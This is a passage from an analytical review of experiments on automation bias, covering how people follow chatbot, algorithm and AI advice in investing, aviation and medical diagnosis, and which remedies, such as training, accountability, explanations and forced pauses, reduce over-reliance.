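The fund with the lower purchase fee is better for investments up to 66 units, and the other is better from 67, whatever the index does. An investor with a calculator could therefore have checked the advice, so the choice is not strategic in the same way as the convoy's route. The strategic element was that the adviser might have had a reason to mislead.

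The researchers randomly decided which fund each adviser would promote. Some investors talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, presented either neutrally or as their bank's chatbot. Others talked to a human who would earn a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors with a human adviser or the bank's chatbot knew that someone might profit from their choice, but not which fund would trigger the payment. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

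| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Human who reported working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

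The chatbots influenced investors much more than the lay advisers did, in both directions. They also appear to have had more influence than the professionals, but only 200 investors had a professional adviser. The gap of about 10 points between the professionals and the two chatbots combined is roughly one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Bad advice also misled people who would probably have chosen well by themselves. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% of those without advice chose the better fund. That share fell to about 48% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund and to 70.5% when a human did.

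This is still not a source effect, because the chatbots and humans wrote their own messages. Investors may have followed the chatbots because the chatbots argued better. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, with the adviser's identity hidden. On a scale from 1 to 9, the chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the gap in successful persuasion from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers also adjusted for features of the advisers' language, the gap was 6.3 points and statistically significant.

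The ratings are suggestive, but GPT-5 mini wrote the chatbot's advice and also did the rating. It may have favoured its own style, in which case the scores would partly reflect who wrote the advice and not just how persuasive it was. The human advisers would also receive the commission themselves, whereas only the bank stood to gain from the chatbot's advice. Investors may have been more suspicious of the human advisers for that reason.

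### Why the results point in different directions

Only some of these experiments can show whether the adviser's identity matters, because the nuclear, pricing and military trust studies did not include a human adviser. The results of the others differ. People favoured the human adviser when choosing a convoy route and the chatbot when choosing a fund. Klingbeil and colleagues report that the AI label led people to over-rely on advice in the trust game, while Voorter found no difference between labels. Several explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied all the factors they involve in the same task.

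The type of task may be one explanation. Comparing fund fees is arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well. Predicting an ambush requires knowledge of the enemy, and an intelligence officer may know things that a map doesn't show. The trust game can be seen as spotting a pattern in past moves or as judging someone's character. If so, people favour the adviser whose apparent strengths suit the problem, and "strategic" is too broad a category to predict which adviser they will choose.

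Stated expertise probably matters as well. The convoy experiments compared a machine with an intelligence officer, while Voorter compared a machine with another participant. In the investment experiment, the gap was smaller with professional advisers than with lay ones. People may be responding to how the particular human and machine compare. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Hou and Jung in which changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm could produce opposite results.

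A third possible explanation, that chatbots have an advantage because they can answer an investor's doubts immediately, has little support in the transcripts. Most investors sent a single message, and they sent about as many to humans as to chatbots. The quality of the first reply may have mattered more than the chance to continue the conversation. In the convoy task, by contrast, the human adviser spoke, while the machine only displayed a map. People may prefer an adviser that explains its recommendation, whether it is a person or a program.

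Researchers could test whether investors respond to the chatbot's arguments or to its machine label by having human advisers send its messages under their own names. If investors followed those messages just as often, the arguments would explain the chatbot's advantage. If they followed them less often, even with the same commission at stake, the label would be the more likely cause.

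## Can training, experience or design remove automation bias?

Experiments have reduced the errors caused by automation bias in several ways, though rarely to zero, and some obvious remedies have failed. The reductions suggest that the bias is not fixed, since a fixed bias would produce the same error rate regardless of training, warnings or the design of the aid.

A remedy can also seem to work because it makes people distrust the aid altogether, so that they reject its good advice along with the bad. A fair test therefore has to count how often people reject good advice, and many of these experiments do not report this.

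The remedies that work also provide evidence about what causes automation bias. If people rely on machines to save effort, remedies should work when they make checking easier or more worthwhile. If people trust machines too much, remedies should work when they reduce that trust. If people's reliance is mostly sensible, they should check more when they have a new reason to, and simply telling them to check should have little effect.

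### Warnings, a second person and an instruction to verify

Skitka tested several remedies in a second NASA experiment, using the same flying task as the first. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and solved multiplication problems. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

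Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids. Their training also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

Crews with the normal training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had to verify and 2.59 for those who had learned about the bias. Omission errors averaged 1.85 of six, and no kind of training changed them significantly. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly affected either type of error.

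According to Skitka, teaching people about the bias worked significantly better than either normal training or an instruction to verify, but the reported numbers support only part of this claim. Skitka reports a test statistic of 12.80 for training, but the averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8 if the groups were the same size. At 3.8, the gap of 1.25 errors between bias training and normal training is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.72 errors between bias training and the instruction to verify could easily be due to chance, so the lesson about bias may have added little to the instruction.

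Even the crews who knew about the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The effort an aid saves explains fairly well why their training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wary student can check a gauge when an alert appears, but catching events the aid doesn't announce means watching everything all the time. If the training had worked by lowering trust in the aid, students should also have become more suspicious when it gave no alert.

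Skitka reports only the errors, so we can't tell whether the trained crews also rejected some correct instructions. Two more such rejections per crew over the four flights would have cancelled the gain.

It is more surprising that adding a second person didn't help. If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Evidently the students in a pair did not monitor independently. Each could rely on the aid or the other student to watch, and the multiplication problems gave one of them a good reason to look away. A second reviewer is a common safeguard but adds little if both reviewers wait for the same alert.

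### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability means people face greater consequences for missing a mistake, but it doesn't change how reliable the machine seems. If accountability reduces automation bias, that supports the view that people rely on the machine to save effort or because relying on it is sensible. Someone who firmly believed the machine would see no reason to check it, even if they were held accountable.

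Holding pilots accountable did not reduce automation bias in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced it in their 2000 paper by making students accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. One possible reason is that airline pilots already expect to answer for their decisions, so an experimenter can do little to make them feel more accountable.

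*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability may have led students with the worse aid to catch more of its mistakes, or it may have led students with the better aid to reject its good advice. Equal error rates alone therefore don't show that accountability helped.

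Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published since 2015 and concluded that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. They cite an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which emphasising responsibility did not significantly increase checking among 93 people using an AI dashboard to select job candidates. The conclusion seems too strong, because their review starts 15 years after the experiment in which accountability worked. The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. Students who have to justify each answer have a reason to look at the gauge, but accountability gives judges a reason to follow an official recommendation if they expect blame for departing from it.

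### Seeing the aid fail

Seeing an aid fail can affect how people use it differently from only knowing that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more than the others did, though still not fully. Commission errors were associated with low levels of checking, but with so few participants the experiment is better evidence about checking than about errors.

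In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored automation well only when its reliability kept changing. This suggests why staged failures help. Nobody would make a real aid erratic on purpose, but a trainer can show people how it fails before they get used to it working.

Both results are evidence against a fixed bias and fit Parasuraman and Manzey's loop of trouble-free use and falling attention. The loop also implies that the benefit of training will fade. Suppose someone sees two failures in 20 practice cases and judges the aid by its record. Their estimate of its failure rate starts at 10% but falls to 0.5% (2 in 400) after another 380 cases without a visible failure. By then the training will have little influence unless they repeat it.

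Early failures can also cause people to reject good advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 participants. Those who first saw the system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors than those who first saw its weaknesses, but the second group underestimated what it could do. In the nuclear-crisis experiment, one earlier mistake returned the launch rate to about its level without an AI adviser, but this suspicion was useful only because the final advice was bad.

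Romeo and Conti report that feedback designed to directly correct people's trust in an aid did not improve the decisions of 160 students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles. If excessive trust caused most of the errors, such feedback should have helped. This is one experiment, and the feedback may have been poor, but the result suggests that seeing an aid fail does more than change people's opinion of it.

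### Skill at the task and familiarity with the aid

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied 27 radiologists who graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

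In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim and colleagues had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table compares the mammography results with these readers' results when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | With a false AI finding |
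|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped the radiologists resist wrong suggestions about mammograms without making them reject more correct ones. Still, even the most experienced were 37 percentage points less accurate after a wrong suggestion than after a correct one. Some of that gap reflects the help from correct suggestions, since the comparison is not with unaided reading.

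The inexperienced readers may also have had good reason to rely on the system. Always copying it would have given the right grade for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced readers graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced readers, who seem the most biased, would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion, at least if all wrong grades are equally serious.

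Experience mainly protected readers against suggestions that were too high. For these suggestions, the study's measure of bias averaged 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among the very experienced. Romeo and Conti report that the groups made similar numbers of errors when a suggestion was too low. They call these omission errors, although the readers were following wrong advice in both cases. Similarly, the NASA training reduced mistaken responses to alarms but not missed problems.

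The brain-scan study included readings made without AI for comparison, which the mammography study did not. But each group contributed only 30 readings of the scans with false findings, apparently from three people. The stable ratings of the very experienced group also do not show that they used the AI well, because their ratings would not have changed if they had ignored it completely.

These results seem to conflict with the 1998 study, in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, but "experience" means different things for the two groups. The radiologists differed in how long they had been reading images, but all of them had used the supposed AI for the same ten cases. As pilots spend more years flying, they gain skill and also a longer history of using automation that worked.

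People who are skilled at a task have reason to rely less on an aid, because their own judgement is more accurate and their checks are quicker and more likely to succeed. But years of using a reliable aid are a reason to check it less. Whether skill or experience with the aid matters more may depend on the error. The radiologists only had to judge an image already in front of them, whereas the pilots had to notice something that nobody had pointed out.

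Skill at a task protects people from automation bias better than seniority does, because seniority alone gives them no way to check the advice. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with AI advice. Those who diagnosed better unaided and those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice, but age made no significant difference. In another study, 150 senior executives choosing research investments overestimated the AI's reliability.

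Dikmen and Burns provide better causal evidence. They had 40 university students evaluate loans using AI predictions, and the students who also received relevant lending knowledge relied less on wrong predictions. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, the difference is less likely to come from other traits of people who become experts.

Among the West Point cadets and the civilians compared with them, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Knowing why a particular aid fails can even lead to overreliance, as it did when students were given an explanation of the contrast detector's errors. People need to recognise when the aid is failing in a particular case, which usually requires knowing the task.

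Sensible reliance explains much of this, because people with less skill have more reason to defer. It explains the very experienced radiologists' results less well, although grading a mammogram takes enough judgement that some of them may have had good reason to be unsure.

### Explanations and forced pauses

Designers often try to prevent over-reliance by having a system explain its advice. Romeo and Conti find that explanations often increase people's willingness to accept advice but not the accuracy of their decisions. In one of the studies they reviewed, 92 radiologists saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of a mammogram that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

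If right and wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations, a convincing explanation is no evidence that an answer is right. People who become more confident after reading it are then making a mistake, unless they use it to check the answer.

Explanations can help people check a machine's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 participants in total. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to verify the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Romeo and Conti add that the task was solving mazes, where a person can follow a marked path and see whether it hits a wall. These results are some of the best evidence for the saved-effort account, because errors fell when checking became easier. They are harder to explain by excessive trust, because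 explanations that are tedious to verify should correct an inflated opinion of the machine just as well as explanations that are easy to verify.

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept the advice, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these with 199 people choosing substitute ingredients. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received simple explanations. They performed about as well when the AI was right, so the interruptions did not noticeably make people reject good advice.

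The participants liked the pauses less and found them more demanding. People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited most, which suggests that a pause gives people a chance to think but can't make them do it. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy such thinking. The methods may also have failed because a prediction of violence is much harder to check than an ingredient list, so people who stopped to think had little way to find the mistake.

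Asking people to judge first can also have a drawback. Cabitza and colleagues compared two procedures with radiologists and cardiologists. When the AI went first, diagnoses were more accurate overall, but wrong advice swayed the doctors more. When the doctors went first, some stuck to their own judgement when the AI disagreed. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, the harm from rejecting good advice could therefore outweigh the benefit of resisting bad advice.

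Romeo and Conti conclude that designers should encourage people to verify advice independently. In the study of job candidates, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, and a warning about possible errors increased checking. But careful people may have been better at the task anyway. Condensing the dashboard into a single score reduced checking without making decisions worse, so some checks were apparently unnecessary.

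Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters", which give reasons to doubt the system's output. Skitka's experiment suggests that the content of such a prompt matters. The word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to check. A reason to doubt a particular recommendation would leave them less to check.

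### Trained physicians and a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians with AI training would still be misled when they were free to ignore the advice. According to MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials, the training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The physicians then diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. These errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

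The physicians given error-free suggestions had an average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given some wrong suggestions. Patel, who reports these figures in a healthcare newsletter, calls this a 14-point reduction. The raw difference is 11.6 points, so the larger number may be a statistically adjusted estimate. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, they differed by about 23 points on the other three.

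The trial shows that this training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Patel goes further and argues that the problem is neurobiology, not education. The trial can't support that claim because every physician in it had received the training, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

The 23-point difference also reflects more than automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. On the three flawed cases, a 23-point difference would mean accuracy of roughly 62% with wrong suggestions and 85% with right ones. If physicians would have scored 70% without any suggestions, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 8 points, and the other 15 points came from not having correct advice. The trial also cannot show whether training made physicians reject good advice, because that would again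 require an untrained group.

A later trial, summarised by Syfrah, is better designed to test a remedy. All the physicians receive recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and some also see the model's general accuracy and a colour showing how confident they should be in each recommendation. Since neither group gets any other advice, a difference in how often physicians accept wrong recommendations can be attributed to the added information.

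The colour has more potential than the accuracy figure, because a physician can't tell from a general figure which recommendation to doubt. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the colour marks 20 cases as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. A physician who checks only those 20 checks an average of 2.5 cases for each wrong one, instead of 10 when checking everything. This would appeal to anyone who skips checks to save effort. But the physician might also reject some of the 12 good recommendations marked as doubtful, and would have less reason than before to question the two wrong ones marked as safe.
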